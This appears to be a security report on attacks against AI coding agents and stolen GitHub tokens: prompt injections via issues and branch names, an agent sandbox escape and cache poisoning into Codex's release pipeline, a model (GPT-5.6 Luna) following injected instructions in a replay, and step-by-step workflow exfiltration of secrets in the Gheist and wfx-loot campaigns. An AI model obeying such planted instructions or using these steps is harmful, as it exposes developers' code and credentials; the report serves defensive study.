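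Two of the attempts, on 3 and 4 April 2026, targeted the agent that labels new issues in OpenAI's Codex repository. GPT-5.6 Luna followed the instructions in both during the replay. Later that year, researchers successfully attacked the same workflow on the real project.

### When the surrounding software fails

Attackers could exploit the branch-name flaw without any mistake by the model. In other cases, the attack began with a mistake by the model, and weaknesses in the surrounding software determined how much further the attacker could get.

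Worty and Madder, researchers at the security company Depi, wrote a GitHub issue that made OpenAI's labelling agent run their commands (*Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, 2026). The agent ran the commands in a sandbox, a restricted space meant to keep them away from anything valuable. The researchers escaped and read secrets from the memory of a process outside it.

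They then used GitHub's cache to reach the release pipeline. Workflows save files in this cache, such as downloaded dependencies, so that later jobs start faster. If an attacker plants a file there from a job with few rights, and a more privileged job later runs it, the attacker's code gets the second job's rights.

In this way Worty and Madder gained control of the pipeline that publishes the Codex package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software. Developers download the package millions of times a month. A real attacker could have put malicious code into a future release, and many developers would have installed it as a routine update. The researchers published their account with OpenAI's permission.

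This agent only suggested labels, but it ran in the same repository as the release process, and the two were not separate enough. Attackers had already used a similar combination in a real attack. Isbarov and colleagues cite Cline's post-mortem on an unauthorised release of its command-line program on 17 February 2026. They describe the case as a prompt injection that led to cache poisoning and credential theft.

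Commercial products have had similar weaknesses. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports two authorised attacks that their team at IBM Research carried out in 2025. The first was on an assistant that customers install as a GitHub App to diagnose and fix issues. The assistant starts work when a developer adds a special tag to an issue.

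An outsider with permission only to open issues could hide instructions in a link with no visible text. The assistant read the instructions once a developer tagged the issue. It could run only commands from an approved list, but some of them could start other programs. The testers used those commands to open a connection from the assistant's container to their own server.

From the container they could reach cloud storage that held copies of other repositories connected to the assistant. They did not need a GitHub token to access this code, so a narrower token would not have protected it. The assistant's developers had argued that a user who tags an issue consents to "any and all actions performed by the agent", which is a weak defence when the user cannot see the instructions.

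The second product was a platform for building chatbots. The testers could run their own code on it, and found security certificates and the addresses of internal services in its container. Some data also remained in the container between sessions, which could have let one user read another's data. Eykholt and colleagues attribute part of the problem to developers relying on cloud systems built for ordinary applications. Those applications perform a fixed set of functions, while an agent can write and run new code in response to a stranger's text.

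### When the leak is on the developer's machine

A thief can also take credentials from the computer where a developer uses an agent. In *Legitimate-Looking Codex Remote UI Secretly Steals Your AI Tokens*, Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, describes an npm package that did this to real users. The package, codexui-android, offered a web page for controlling Codex remotely. It worked as advertised and had about 27,000 downloads a week.

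The package was harmless for its first month. The Hacker News (2026) reports that its publisher then added code that ran every time the program started, probably after waiting to win users' trust. The code read the user's Codex sign-in file, auth.json, and sent the contents to an outside server. The server's name imitated Sentry, a common error-reporting service, so the traffic looked routine. The theft code appeared only in the npm version, so a developer checking the source on GitHub would have found nothing wrong.

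Two Android apps from the same publisher always installed the latest version of the package when they started. They exposed anyone who signed in to Codex through them. The package's author briefly claimed to have lost access to the npm account, then replaced that statement with one that did not address the findings.

The package carried out the auth.json theft that BeyondTrust had described in March. It took OpenAI tokens, not GitHub tokens, so a thief would have needed to use the victim's Codex account to reach any repositories. Eriksen says the stolen refresh token, which a program uses to get new access tokens, does not expire.

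The download figure is a poor measure of the number of victims, because one person or automated system can download a package many times, and the code sent nothing if it found no Codex credentials on the machine.

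## What a stolen token can reach

The damage a thief can do with a token depends on its reach, meaning the repositories it covers and the actions it allows on each. The Codex flaw exposed both user access tokens and installation access tokens, which can differ widely in reach even within one company.

### The rules for app tokens

According to GitHub's guide for app developers, a user access token works on a repository only if the user has access to the repository, the account that owns it has installed the app there, and the app has permission for the action.

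These limits are easier to compare when written as sets. Take every possible pair of a repository and an action, such as "push code to the payments repository". Let U be all the pairs that GitHub allows the user. Let G₁ be all the pairs that one account granted when it installed the app, G₂ the pairs that a second account granted, and so on. Then the reach of each token is:

- **User access token:** U ∩ (G₁ ∪ G₂ ∪ …)
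- **Installation access token for the first account:** G₁

The sign ∪ combines sets, and ∩ keeps only what two sets have in common.

In GitHub's example, an app has access to repositories A and B, the user has access to B and C, and the user token covers only B. The token's permissions are limited in the same way. If the app can write to a repository but the user can only read it, the token can only read it. A repository's administrator can change its settings, but a thief with that person's user token can't do so if the app lacks the permission.

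According to GitHub, whether a request with an installation token succeeds depends only on the app's permissions, not the user's. By default, the token covers every repository and permission granted to the installation, although an application can request a narrower one.

The one exception to the formula for user tokens is that they can also read public repositories where nobody has installed the app. This gives a thief nothing new, because anyone can read those.

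### A worked example

Suppose a developer can access 120 of an employer's 300 repositories, 15 personal repositories and 40 in an open-source organisation. The employer and the developer have each installed the Codex connector on all their own repositories, but the open-source organisation has not.

The developer's user token can reach 120 + 15 = 135 repositories. It cannot reach the employer's other 180, because the developer has no access to them, or the 40 open-source ones, because the app is not installed there.

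The employer's installation token covers all 300 of the employer's repositories, including the 180 that the developer cannot access, but none of the developer's personal ones. A thief interested in the employer would prefer this token, even if the task that exposed it belonged to a junior employee with very little access.

The two tokens may also allow different actions. Suppose the developer can push code to 50 of the 120 work repositories and only read the other 70. The user token allows pushing to 65 repositories: those 50 and the 15 personal ones. The installation token allows pushing to all 300 if the app has write permission.

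Suppose the employer's administrator limits the installation to ten chosen repositories instead of all of them, and the developer can use eight of the ten. The user token can then reach only 8 + 15 = 23 repositories, and the installation token only ten. The developer can still use all 120 work repositories by signing in to GitHub directly, so the change causes little inconvenience unless the developer wants Codex to work on the others.

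Another organisation's decision can also widen a token's reach. If the open-source organisation installs the connector on all its repositories, the developer's user token gains access to 40 more, without any action by the employer.

| Where the connector is installed | User token | Employer's installation token |
|---|---|---|
| All employer and personal repositories | 135 | 300 |
| Ten employer repositories and all personal ones | 23 | 10 |
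| All employer, personal and open-source repositories | 175 | 300 |

Anyone with a user token can use GitHub's API to list the installations the token can access and the repositories in each, so a thief does not have to guess any of these numbers.

### Why a user token can cross organisations

A person normally has one GitHub account and may belong to several organisations. A user token can therefore cover repositories in all of those organisations that have installed the app. In the formula, this is the union of G₁, G₂ and so on.

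*Connect a Personal GitHub Account and Multiple Organizations to ChatGPT, Codex*, a July 2026 post on OpenAI's forum, describes such a setup. A developer had hundreds of repositories, divided between a personal account and the organisations of two companies, and wanted Codex to make one inventory of them. ChatGPT allowed only one GitHub connection. The developer kept that connection and installed the connector three times, once for the personal account and once for each organisation. Codex then listed private repositories from all three.

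The post is about convenience and does not specify which tokens Codex used, but under GitHub's rules a single user token for that developer could cover all three sets of repositories. A thief who stole it through a branch in one company's project could read the other company's private code, even if the two companies had never worked together.

An installation token can't cross organisations in this way, because GitHub does not let an application add repositories from outside the installation. The thief would need another token to reach a second company.

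Some organisations add a barrier by requiring members to sign in through the company's own login system, using a standard called SAML. According to GitHub, a user who authorises an app without an active SAML session may not see the organisation's resources through it. A token from such an authorisation presumably couldn't reach that organisation's private code. This protection lasts only until the employee signs in and authorises the app again, which anyone who wants to use Codex at work has to do.

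### How other GitHub tokens compare

Coding agents also run with personal access tokens and workflow tokens, especially on developers' own machines and in GitHub Actions. The table shows how the rules for each type of token apply to the original example, leaving out read access to public repositories.

| Token | Repositories it covers | Actions it allows | Most it could cover in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
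| User access token | Those open to both the user and the app | Those allowed to both the user and the app | 135 |
| Installation access token | Those that one account granted to the app | Those that the account granted to the app | 300 |
| Classic personal access token | All those open to its creator | The creator's rights, within broad scopes | 175 |
| Fine-grained personal access token | Chosen repositories of one owner | The creator's rights, within chosen permissions | 120 |
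| Workflow token | The one that contains the workflow | Those set in the workflow file or by default | 1 |

The classic token covers more of the developer's repositories than the Codex user token because its access does not depend on where anyone has installed an app. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, it can access every organisation repository its creator can, as well as all the creator's personal repositories. An organisation's owners can restrict such tokens, which would reduce the 175.

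GitHub recommends fine-grained tokens, but some people can't use them. Outside collaborators on an organisation's repository need a classic token, as does anyone writing to a public repository that belongs to neither them nor an organisation they have joined. Open-source contributors therefore often have a practical reason to hold classic tokens, the type that would expose the most if stolen.

The workflow token is a special case of the installation token. When a repository's owner turns on GitHub Actions, GitHub installs its own app on the repository and limits the token to that repository. *The GitHub Actions `permissions` Block* (2026) lists write access to code, issues, pull requests and published packages among the defaults for workflows that specify no permissions, although owners can choose a more restrictive default. Once a workflow's author lists any permissions, GitHub denies all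 others except read access to basic information about the repository.

### What the Codex connector could do

The Codex connector requested broad permissions and had read and write access to actions, code, issues, pull requests and workflows. A user who was setting it up copied the list from GitHub's settings page into *Agent unable to write to GitHub*, another post on OpenAI's forum.

A notice GitHub sent in July 2025 supports this. It told the owners of OpenSC, a group of open-source projects for smart cards, that OpenAI's "ChatGPT Connector", apparently the same app under an earlier name, was requesting additional permissions. The notice, quoted in a reply by Michał T. (2025) on the project's mailing list, shows that the app already had the same five kinds of write access and could read metadata, which is basic information about a repository.

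Each permission gives a thief different opportunities:

| Permission | What a thief could do |
|---|---|
| Code | Copy all files and their history, create branches and push commits |
| Pull requests | Read reviews, open or edit pull requests, and merge them if the repository's rules allow it |
| Issues | Read private bug reports, post comments, and edit or close issues |
| Actions | Read the logs and output files of automated jobs, and start, repeat or cancel jobs |
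| Workflows | Add or change the files that determine which commands those jobs run |

A thief with only read access can still do serious harm. Private code may be a company's main asset, and private issues may describe unfixed security holes. Job logs can show how a company builds and releases its software.

A thief with write access to issues and pull requests can also impersonate the victim, because GitHub attributes anything done with a user token to the user. A comment appears beside the victim's picture, with only a small badge to show that it came through an app. The thief could ask a colleague to merge a change, and could perhaps approve a pull request in the victim's name. Actions taken with an installation token appear under the app's name, which colleagues may also trust if they are used to seeing Codex's work.

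The new permissions in the 2025 notice were read-only and covered the results of automated checks, the status of commits and the list of the organisation's members. The member list would help a thief choose the next target.

An app's new permissions take effect on an account only after the account's owner approves them. If the owner refuses, that installation keeps its old permissions. The same user token may therefore allow more on one organisation's repositories than on another's. But approval is a weak safeguard when nobody is following what an app does. The OpenSC owner who received the notice did not know who had installed the connector a month earlier, and asked the others what to do.

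The lists do not include permission to manage Actions secrets or administer a repository, both of which GitHub grants separately. Without the administration permission, a thief could not use the token to remove branch protection or add a collaborator, even if the victim was an administrator.

Limits built into an OpenAI product do not apply to someone who steals its token. *Agent unable to write to GitHub* is a complaint that a ChatGPT agent could not open a pull request, even though GitHub showed that it had write access. The block was probably in OpenAI's software. A thief would send requests directly to GitHub, which checks only the token's permissions.

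### Why permission to edit workflows matters most

Permission to edit workflow files matters most because a thief can use it to obtain the repository's Actions secrets, which can give access to systems outside GitHub. The other four permissions mainly concern material stored on GitHub.

A thief could exploit this in a few steps:

1. The thief pushes a new branch that contains a workflow file set to run on every push.
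2. GitHub starts the job, using the version of the file on that branch.
3. The job requests the repository's secrets, and GitHub supplies them.
4. Commands in the job send the secrets to the thief.

A rule requiring review before a merge does not prevent the theft, because nobody has to merge the branch. *GitHub · Authentication* lists a separate permission for managing secrets, which the thief doesn't need either. That permission lets an app create and replace secrets, but GitHub's interface does not return their values.

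GitHub treats editing workflow files as a special risk, and in April 2020 it introduced a separate permission for apps that do it. Permission to write code is not enough, and neither is the similarly named Actions permission, which covers running jobs. In *Workflows vs actions*, a 2021 forum thread, a developer tried to update a workflow file from an automated job, and GitHub rejected the push. The developer then tried to add the missing permission to the workflow token, but GitHub does not offer it for that token. According to a reply in the thread, this restriction prevents workflows from triggering one another endlessly. It also means that someone who steals only a workflow token can't use it to rewrite the project's workflows.

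Codex needs the permission for tasks such as repairing a broken workflow, because GitHub would otherwise reject the change. But many users never ask it to do this. In its instructions for companies that set up their own GitHub app for ChatGPT, OpenAI recommends adding write permissions, including this one, only where they are needed.

Withholding permission to edit workflows would make stealing secrets harder but not impossible. Many workflows run a script from the repository, such as its tests. A thief who can push code could change the script and wait for an existing job to run it. That would expose only the secrets the job already receives, and many test jobs receive none. With permission to edit workflows, the thief can request any secret available to the repository.

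Owners can protect their most valuable secrets by placing them in a GitHub deployment environment, which can require a person's approval or accept jobs only from certain branches. A workflow on a thief's new branch would then not receive the secrets automatically. The permission is much less useful to a thief in a repository with no secrets.

### Did the flaw expose a victim's "entire codebase"?

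The Hacker News reported that Kinnaird McQuade, BeyondTrust's chief security architect, wrote on X that the flaw gave "read/write access to a victim's entire codebase". Under GitHub's rules, this could be true for some victims but not all.

If the victim is the developer in the example, the stolen user token covers 135 of the 175 repositories the developer can use. If the victim is the employer, the same token covers 120 of its 300 repositories. The statement would be accurate for a small company that lets every developer use every repository and has installed the connector on all of them, but wrong for OpenSC, where the connector had access to only one project, libp11.

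A company that keeps all its code in a monorepo may expose all of it by installing the connector on that one repository. As Plumb points out, GitHub Apps receive permissions for whole repositories, so an administrator can't use those permissions to limit a token to certain directories. To keep sensitive code out of the token's reach, the company would have to move it to another repository.

The claim of "read/write" access is stronger for reading than for writing. On a repository where the victim has write access, a thief could push new branches and open pull requests. Branch protection could stop the thief from changing the main branch without a review, but it would not stop the thief from copying the code.

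An installation token could better justify McQuade's wording, because it can cover all 300 of the employer's repositories, including those the victim has no right to access. But if OpenAI had requested a token limited to the repository under review, a thief would have reached only that repository. The press accounts do not report how many repositories the researchers' stolen tokens covered. OpenAI's fixes included reducing the GitHub token's access, which suggests that at least some of the earlier tokens had more access than Codex needed.

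## How access spreads from one repository to others

A thief with a stolen token can reach other repositories in three ways. The thief can use the token on the victim's other repositories, or plant malicious content there that steals the tokens of other people who run an agent on them. The thief can also change a workflow so that it exposes the Actions secrets, which may give access to cloud accounts and package registries.

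In 2026, thieves used these methods to copy code and collect secrets on a large scale. So far, only researchers have demonstrated the trap for agent users, and nobody has shown it spreading through several repositories in turn.

### Using the token on the victim's other repositories

A thief who only wants to copy code needs just the token. GitHub will list the repositories the token covers, and a program can then clone each one.

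Between mid-May and early June 2026, an attacker used stolen personal access tokens to access the repositories of several organisations. CraftedSignal's *Coordinated Campaign Exploiting Compromised GitHub Personal Access Tokens* (2026) summarises the findings of the cloud security company Wiz. The attacker first surveyed the repositories through GitHub's API, then made a few requests to confirm that the tokens worked, and then used automation to clone large amounts of private code.

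Datadog Security Labs, which tracks such campaigns, found that mapping an organisation's users and repositories rarely gives an attacker meaningful access by itself. However, some of the attackers it tracked used tokens belonging to real users, who had posted them by accident or had malware on their computers. An attacker with such a token can go straight from mapping to copying any private code the token gives access to.

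Attackers stole code from GitHub itself in this way. According to the security company Sophos, a group called TeamPCP got a poisoned extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code onto a GitHub employee's machine. The extension collected tokens and other secrets, and the group used stolen credentials to clone about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories. GitHub believes the theft did not affect customers' repositories.

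In the best-known earlier case, GitHub announced in April 2022 that someone had stolen OAuth tokens issued to two outside services, Heroku, which hosts applications, and Travis CI, which runs automated tests. Users had connected these services to their GitHub accounts, much as Codex users do now. The thief listed the organisations that each user belonged to, chose targets among them and downloaded private repositories from dozens of organisations.

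One target was npm, which GitHub owns. GitHub believed that the thief had found a key for Amazon's cloud in npm's private code and used it to get into npm's systems. Heroku later reported that the thief had downloaded its customers' tokens from one of its databases, so those customers were not at fault. Any company that stores GitHub tokens for many users, including the maker of a coding agent, could expose all of those tokens in a single breach.

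### From a forum upload to OpenAI's own code

Someone who takes over an account with a connected agent may not need to extract a token. In September 2026, Hacktron researchers reached OpenAI's internal monorepo through an employee's ChatGPT account, after starting from an image upload on the company's community forum.

Whoever controls such an account can ask Codex to read the code or open a pull request, and Codex uses its own GitHub access to do so.

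Spread between repositories matters less when a company keeps its projects in a single repository (a monorepo), because an intruder may be able to move between projects without a second credential.

### Setting a trap for other agent users

The branch-name flaw could have let a thief use each stolen token to steal more. Suppose the thief takes a developer's token in one repository, and the token also allows pushing to ten others. The thief creates the same disguised branch in all ten. When somebody else starts a Codex task on one of those branches, the thief gets that person's token too, which may give access to repositories that the first token did not.

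A simple model shows how fast this could grow. Let k be the number of further repositories that each stolen token opens, m the number of other agent users in each, and p the probability that any one of them starts a task on the trapped branch. The expected number of further thefts from one stolen token is then:

**k × m × p**

If a stolen token opens ten repositories (k = 10) with three new users in each (m = 3), and 40% of those users have their own tokens stolen (p = 0.4), one theft leads to 10 × 3 × 0.4 = 12 more. If each of those tokens also opens ten new repositories with three new users in each, the next round brings 144 thefts and the one after that 1,728.

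With k = 0, the result is 0 × 3 × 0.4 = 0. If a token covers only the repository where it was stolen, the thief can't use it to set a trap in another one. The original trap can still catch that repository's other users, but if their tokens are equally narrow, the thefts won't spread to other repositories.

Even if theft spreads beyond the first victim's repositories, the total stays small when k × m × p is below 1, because each round is then smaller than the last on average. With k = 2, m = 1 and p = 0.4, each theft leads to an average of 0.8 more, and the expected total is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 thefts, including the first.

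The model depends on several assumptions:

- The token allows the thief to create branches in all k repositories, and the thief does so before it expires.
- Every repository has the same number of agent users, and each user is equally likely to start a task on the trapped branch.
- Nobody notices the trap, and the flaw remains open.
- There is no overlap, so every user and every repository is new to the thief.

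The last assumption is the least realistic, because colleagues tend to use many of the same repositories. If the same three people use all ten, the thief can steal tokens from at most three people, however many traps there are. Each person avoids all ten traps with a probability of 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, if the choices are independent. The expected number of new victims is therefore just under three, not 12. The next round would add almost no victims, because the thief would already have tokens from most of the team. Overlap does little to limit the spread when the victims belong to different teams or organisations.

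The value of p is also a guess. It would be high if the thief has administrator rights and can make the trapped branch the default, and lower if the thief has to wait for someone to choose an odd branch or ask Codex to review it.

Phantom Labs stole tokens from several users of one repository, but did not report using one victim's token to plant an attack in a second repository. The idea that access could spread this way from one repository to the next is an inference from what the tokens allowed.

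OpenAI has closed this route, but the same arithmetic applies to other traps, such as hostile instructions in a guidance file, where p also depends on how often the model follows the instructions. If 40% of users start a task on the trapped branch and the model follows the instructions one time in four, p falls to 0.1 and the number of further thefts falls from 12 to three.

Attackers have already set similar traps for developers in general. In one campaign described below, they changed projects so that installing their dependencies would run a hidden script. A coding agent that installs dependencies during setup would presumably run the script too. Smith (2026), in *Two GitHub Campaigns, One Weak Point*, also lists the configurations of AI coding assistants among the blind spots that two campaigns in autumn 2026 revealed.

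### Changing a workflow to collect secrets

A thief can reach systems outside GitHub by pushing a workflow that reads the repository's Actions secrets. Anyone with write access to a repository can read every secret configured in it, according to GitHub's documentation, cited in The Hacker News' *Gheist Uses Stolen GitHub Tokens to Steal Private Repository Secrets* (2026). An app's token may also need separate permission to edit workflow files.

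*Introducing Secret Exfiltration Protection for GitHub Actions* (Sharma, 2026) calls the workflow file "the cash-out", the step where an attacker uses a stolen token to get other passwords and keys. Sharma works for StepSecurity, which sells a product that blocks this kind of theft, but the campaigns of 2026 support the description.

Even a repository with no stored cloud key can give a thief access to a cloud account. Many teams replace stored keys with a standard called OIDC. GitHub issues each job a signed statement naming its repository and branch, and the cloud provider exchanges the statement for temporary credentials. In Amazon's cloud, AWS, the job takes on a role, which is a set of permissions. If the role accepts any branch of the repository, a thief who can push a new branch can run a job that takes on the role.

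Wiz's incident responders have dealt with several intrusions of this kind. According to Wiz's *Code to Cloud Attacks*, attackers used to search stolen code for keys developers had left in it. In the newer cases, they abused the trust between repositories and cloud accounts, and the stolen tokens had only a developer's ordinary permissions.

Two automation accounts belonging to the software company HashiCorp pushed secret-stealing code to 12 repositories, and none of it was merged (Singh, 2026, *Two HashiCorp Bots Pushed Secret-Stealing Code to 12 Repositories*). Some of the code was in new workflows, and some was in test files for the Go programming language, which existing jobs often run automatically.

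Accounts that companies use for routine chores across many projects are attractive targets because a single one may have write access to far more repositories than any developer needs.

### Gheist

Since 15 September 2026, Wiz has tracked a campaign that tries to collect secrets from every repository a stolen token covers. *Gheist* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) names the campaign after the label the attackers' tool attaches to its GitHub requests. McCarthy and Ramati recovered more than 13,500 planted branches from more than 850 compromised accounts.

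For each repository, the tool works as follows:

1. It creates a branch with a name that suggests routine maintenance.
2. It commits a new workflow file in the name of the token's owner, which starts a job.
3. The job prints the repository's secrets into its log, encoded so that GitHub does not recognise and mask them.
4. The tool downloads the log through GitHub's API and deletes the record of the job seconds later.

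The attacker extracts the secrets through GitHub itself, so a company can't stop the theft by blocking an attacker's server. One version of the tool also runs a job for each of the repository's deployment environments, where teams often keep the credentials for their live systems. An environment therefore protects secrets only if the owner has restricted which jobs can use it.

The 13,500 branches were attempts. In July 2026, GitHub began holding suspicious jobs in public repositories until a collaborator approves them. Every public Gheist job that McCarthy and Ramati checked was still waiting for approval, so its commands had never run.

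The hold does not cover private repositories or GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that companies run themselves. There, the logs record jobs that finished before the tool deleted them. The organisations' own workflows also ran on the planted branches and took on AWS roles. This proves jobs ran without approval, but not that the thieves obtained the credentials for those roles. Wiz has not published how many organisations lost secrets.

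In some large organisations, the attackers used the tokens of several employees and automation accounts within minutes. They cloned private repositories before planting the workflow. Hours later, someone used cloud credentials from the same organisation to list the contents of AWS Secrets Manager, a service for storing passwords and keys. The timing suggests that the attackers moved from GitHub into the cloud, but The Hacker News points out that Wiz did not establish where those credentials came from or who used them.

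On 19 October the attackers added a job for self-hosted runners, which are a company's own machines for running GitHub jobs. Most jobs run on temporary machines at GitHub, which hold little that a thief could use apart from the job's own secrets. A self-hosted runner may hold other credentials and have access to the company's internal network. The new job searched for 31 kinds of token, including keys for AI services, and tried to escape its container to search the rest of the machine. It had several bugs, such as looking for the wrong key file, so it probably collected less than the attackers intended.

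### wfx-loot

A much larger campaign, which the security company Aikido named wfx-loot, began on 10 November 2026. Aikido counted 4,837 compromised accounts, 61,764 repositories that the attacker had probed and at least 1,835 where the secret-stealing script had run, up from 1,806 in the first reports (Bailey, 2026, *wfx-loot*).

In each repository, the attacker first opened a harmless pull request about "dependency audit notes" to test whether the token allowed writing. In some repositories the attacker then pushed a script of about 1,500 lines, usually into an existing workflow. Once the script had run, the attacker reversed the change and deleted the record of the job, often within a minute. The only remaining trace may be a missing number in the list of past jobs, according to *Check your GitHub repos* (Zorz, 2026).

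The script ran in about 3% of the repositories that the attacker probed. The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026) explains that in most of the others, either the attacker pushed nothing more, or the repository's settings or the account's permissions blocked the script. The security company SafeDep separately found malicious commits in 8,093 repositories over about 40 hours. Its count exceeds Aikido's 1,835 because it includes repositories where the script never ran.

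Both companies could see only public repositories. The script has settings for private ones, so the real total may be considerably higher. GitHub's hold on suspicious jobs had stopped Gheist, but it clearly did not stop this campaign in public repositories, possibly because the attacker mostly altered existing workflows, while Gheist added new files that may have been easier to recognise.

The script collects Actions secrets, cloud credentials and tokens for AI tools, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Cursor and Copilot. It then tries to use the cloud credentials. In AWS, it creates long-lasting keys and changes a role so that any AWS account can use it. In Azure, it adds a credential that lets the repository's workflows sign in. If an owner replaces every stolen token but misses these changes, the attacker can still get back in.

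The script can also attack the rules that protect a project's main branch by forging a result that marks the required tests as passed. This works if the rules rely only on tests, but a required review by a person would still be an obstacle.

The attacker also put the script in a hook that npm runs when someone installs a project's dependencies, a method similar to the trap for agent users. SafeDep found it there in 771 repositories. A developer who downloaded the project in the short time before the attacker reversed the change could have run the script on their own computer. The script could then have taken that developer's credentials, which might give access to other repositories. SafeDep advises anyone who installed an affected version to treat the machine as compromised.

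The script also got into published software, because some projects automatically release a new version when their code changes. These releases carried it into a Go module and a package on Packagist, the PHP package registry. The PHP package was dangerous to install, but the Go module contained the script only in a workflow file, which Go does not run when it builds the software. Aikido found at least 50 compromised users who appeared to publish packages, so the attacker could have reached many more people this way. However, Aikido believes the attacker was mainly after the secrets in workflows.

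### How contributors connect separate organisations

One user access token can cover several organisations, so a thief could use a series of traps to move between companies that share no projects or staff. Suppose Ana works for a bank and maintains an open-source library in her spare time, and both the bank and the library have installed the Codex connector. A thief sets a trap in one of the bank's repositories and steals Ana's user access token. The token also covers the library, so the thief sets another trap there. When Ben, who works for a hospital, uses Codex on the library, the thief gets his token, which also covers the hospital's code.

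The bank and the hospital are connected only through the library, and neither can see who has access to the other's repositories. The bank could limit the connector to a few of its own repositories, but this would not reduce Ana's access to the library. A thief could also start with an installation access token and use it to set a trap for people whose user tokens work in more than one organisation.

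The wfx-loot figures show how often real accounts provide such connections. Zorz reports that 10,431 of the attacker's test pull requests went to repositories that the compromised account did not own. These were about one in six of the repositories probed. The accounts could write to them because the account holders were collaborators or members of an organisation. StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* reports that the attacker also pushed commits to well-known projects, including repositories of the file-sharing software Nextcloud and the browser-testing tool WebdriverIO.

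These counts also provide a rough check on the spread model, and they suggest that k = 10 may be too high. The attacker probed about 13 repositories per account, which is close to 10, but only about two of the 13 belonged to somebody else, and many personal repositories probably have no other agent users. With k = 2 and the other values unchanged, the model gives 2.4 further thefts instead of 12.

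An average of two also hides large differences between accounts. Most may give no further access, while one busy maintainer may have write access to hundreds of shared projects. A thief who stole that maintainer's token early would get much further than the average suggests. The comparison is only approximate, because most of the wfx-loot credentials were subject to different rules than a Codex token, and Aikido could not count private repositories.

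### Where the thieves got their tokens

None of these investigations traced the stolen tokens to a coding agent. For Gheist, the sources McCarthy and Ramati could identify were infostealers and earlier attacks on software suppliers. An infostealer is malware that copies saved passwords and tokens from a computer, and criminals trade the stolen data. One of the supplier attacks was the March 2026 compromise of Trivy, a widely used security scanner.

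Infostealers also seem to have supplied credentials for an earlier campaign, Megalodon, in May 2026. According to The Hacker News (2026), the security company Hudson Rock matched 331 of 978 usernames linked to the affected repositories with computers infected with infostealers. That third of the usernames is not enough to explain the whole campaign, although Hudson Rock called its conclusion definitive and found further infections by searching for email addresses. A match also shows only that an account's owner once had an infected computer, and the thief may have obtained the token in some other way.

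The origin of the wfx-loot tokens is still unknown. Aikido's analysis does not explain it, and StepSecurity traced only a small share of the tokens. StepSecurity found that the attacker had made 173 of the test pull requests, from 19 accounts, with tokens issued to the GitHub App of Fly.io, a cloud hosting company. These tokens are user access tokens, the same type that the Codex flaw exposed.

StepSecurity found no evidence of a breach at Fly.io and could not determine how the attacker got the tokens. On 12 November, Fly.io reset every connection between its users' accounts and GitHub but gave no reason in its status notice, *GitHub connections reset* (2026). For most of the campaign, the attacker used other credentials, such as personal access tokens.

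The Fly.io tokens are the closest real example of what a thief could do with a token from a coding agent's app. StepSecurity lists write access to code, actions and pull requests among the app's permissions, and considers these enough for every step of the attack. It does not mention permission to edit workflow files. Without that permission, the attacker could still have hidden the script in an ordinary file that an existing workflow runs, which StepSecurity found in some of the affected projects.

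Several attackers may use the same stolen access. Fifty-seven of the accounts in Gheist's first phase had also been victims of Megalodon. On 18 October, 25 Gheist accounts created repositories within nine minutes of each other, apparently to get free computing power from GitHub. Aikido found more than 100 repositories where the wfx-loot attacker had put the script into workflow files left by GhostAction, a campaign from the month before. Aikido believes different people ran the two campaigns. An owner who removes one attacker's files without revoking the token may therefore soon face another attacker.

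## Limiting the repositories and permissions a token covers

A thief can't use a token that covers only one repository to get into another. The agent's vendor, the owner of a GitHub organisation and the individual developer can each limit a token this way, but they control different settings.

### Installing the app on selected repositories

An organisation's owner can install a coding agent's app on only selected repositories, and a developer can do the same for personal repositories. Any token the app gets for that account can then cover at most those repositories.

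Mistral recommends selecting only the repositories the work needs. According to its guide, the "all repositories" option also covers repositories created later. A company that chose this option when it had only a few harmless projects could therefore expose a sensitive new one without anyone deciding to.

An owner can also limit who uses the agent. OpenAI lets companies turn on Codex cloud for specific groups of employees. This reduces the number of tokens that can be stolen, although each token still covers as much as before.

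### Withholding permission to edit workflows

An owner who installs another company's app can choose which repositories it can access but can't remove individual permissions, because the vendor sets them. A company that wants to grant fewer permissions has to register its own GitHub App, if the agent supports that.

The most valuable permission to leave out is the one for editing workflow files, which a thief could use to collect Actions secrets.

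A vendor could keep the "workflows" permission for its app but leave it out of ordinary tokens, requesting it only when a user asks the agent to repair a workflow. Code published by Windmill, an automation platform, shows that an app can list permissions when it requests a token, and that "workflows" is a separate entry whose only level is write.

### Requesting a token for one repository and one task

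An app can get a new installation access token for each task. According to GitHub, the request works like this:

1. The app identifies itself with a signed message, which proves that it holds the app's private key.
2. It names the installation, and so the account whose repositories it wants to use.
3. It can list up to 500 repositories that the token should cover.
4. It can list the permissions the token should have, with a level such as read or write for each.
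5. GitHub returns a token with those limits, which expires after an hour.

Steps 3 and 4 are optional, and an app that skips both gets a token that covers everything in the installation. A vendor therefore has to write extra code to get a narrower token.

If a coding agent's task is to fix a test in a payments repository, the vendor could request a token limited to that repository, with write access to its contents and pull requests. A thief could still do harm there, but could not use the token to open the company's other private repositories.

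Only the vendor can narrow a token this way. The owner's settings page on GitHub shows what the installation allows, which may be much more than the vendor requests for a task. GitHub also lets an app exchange a user access token for one with fewer repositories and permissions, so a vendor can narrow the token and still act on the developer's behalf.

Per-task tokens protect against leaks from the container, but not against a break-in at the vendor. A thief who obtained the app's private key could request new tokens for every repository in every installation. Limiting each installation to selected repositories reduces that damage too, so it is worth doing even if the vendor already issues narrow tokens.

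### Giving review tasks read-only access

An agent needs only read access to clone a repository and review a change. Posting the review requires permission to write to pull requests, but the vendor's servers could post it without putting the token with write access in the container.

Read-only access would have reduced the harm from the Codex branch-name flaw, even for tasks that later changed code. The hostile commands ran while Codex was preparing the repository, before it had any changes to push. With a read-only token, a thief could have copied the code but not pushed a workflow or altered the repository to attack other users. Codex could have requested a second token with write access after the model finished.

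The vendor can't always tell in advance which tasks will need write access. A developer may ask for a review in one comment and a fix in the next. Starting with read access and adding write access later would cover both requests, but it would make the system more complicated.

### Approving fine-grained personal access tokens

Developers can give an agent a fine-grained personal access token, and an organisation's owners can require approval before such a token works on the organisation's private repositories. Owners see what the developer has requested and can refuse a token that covers too much.

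The owner also has to block classic tokens, or developers can avoid the approval process by creating one. The developer in the example could limit a fine-grained token to eight work repositories, whereas a classic token would cover 175.

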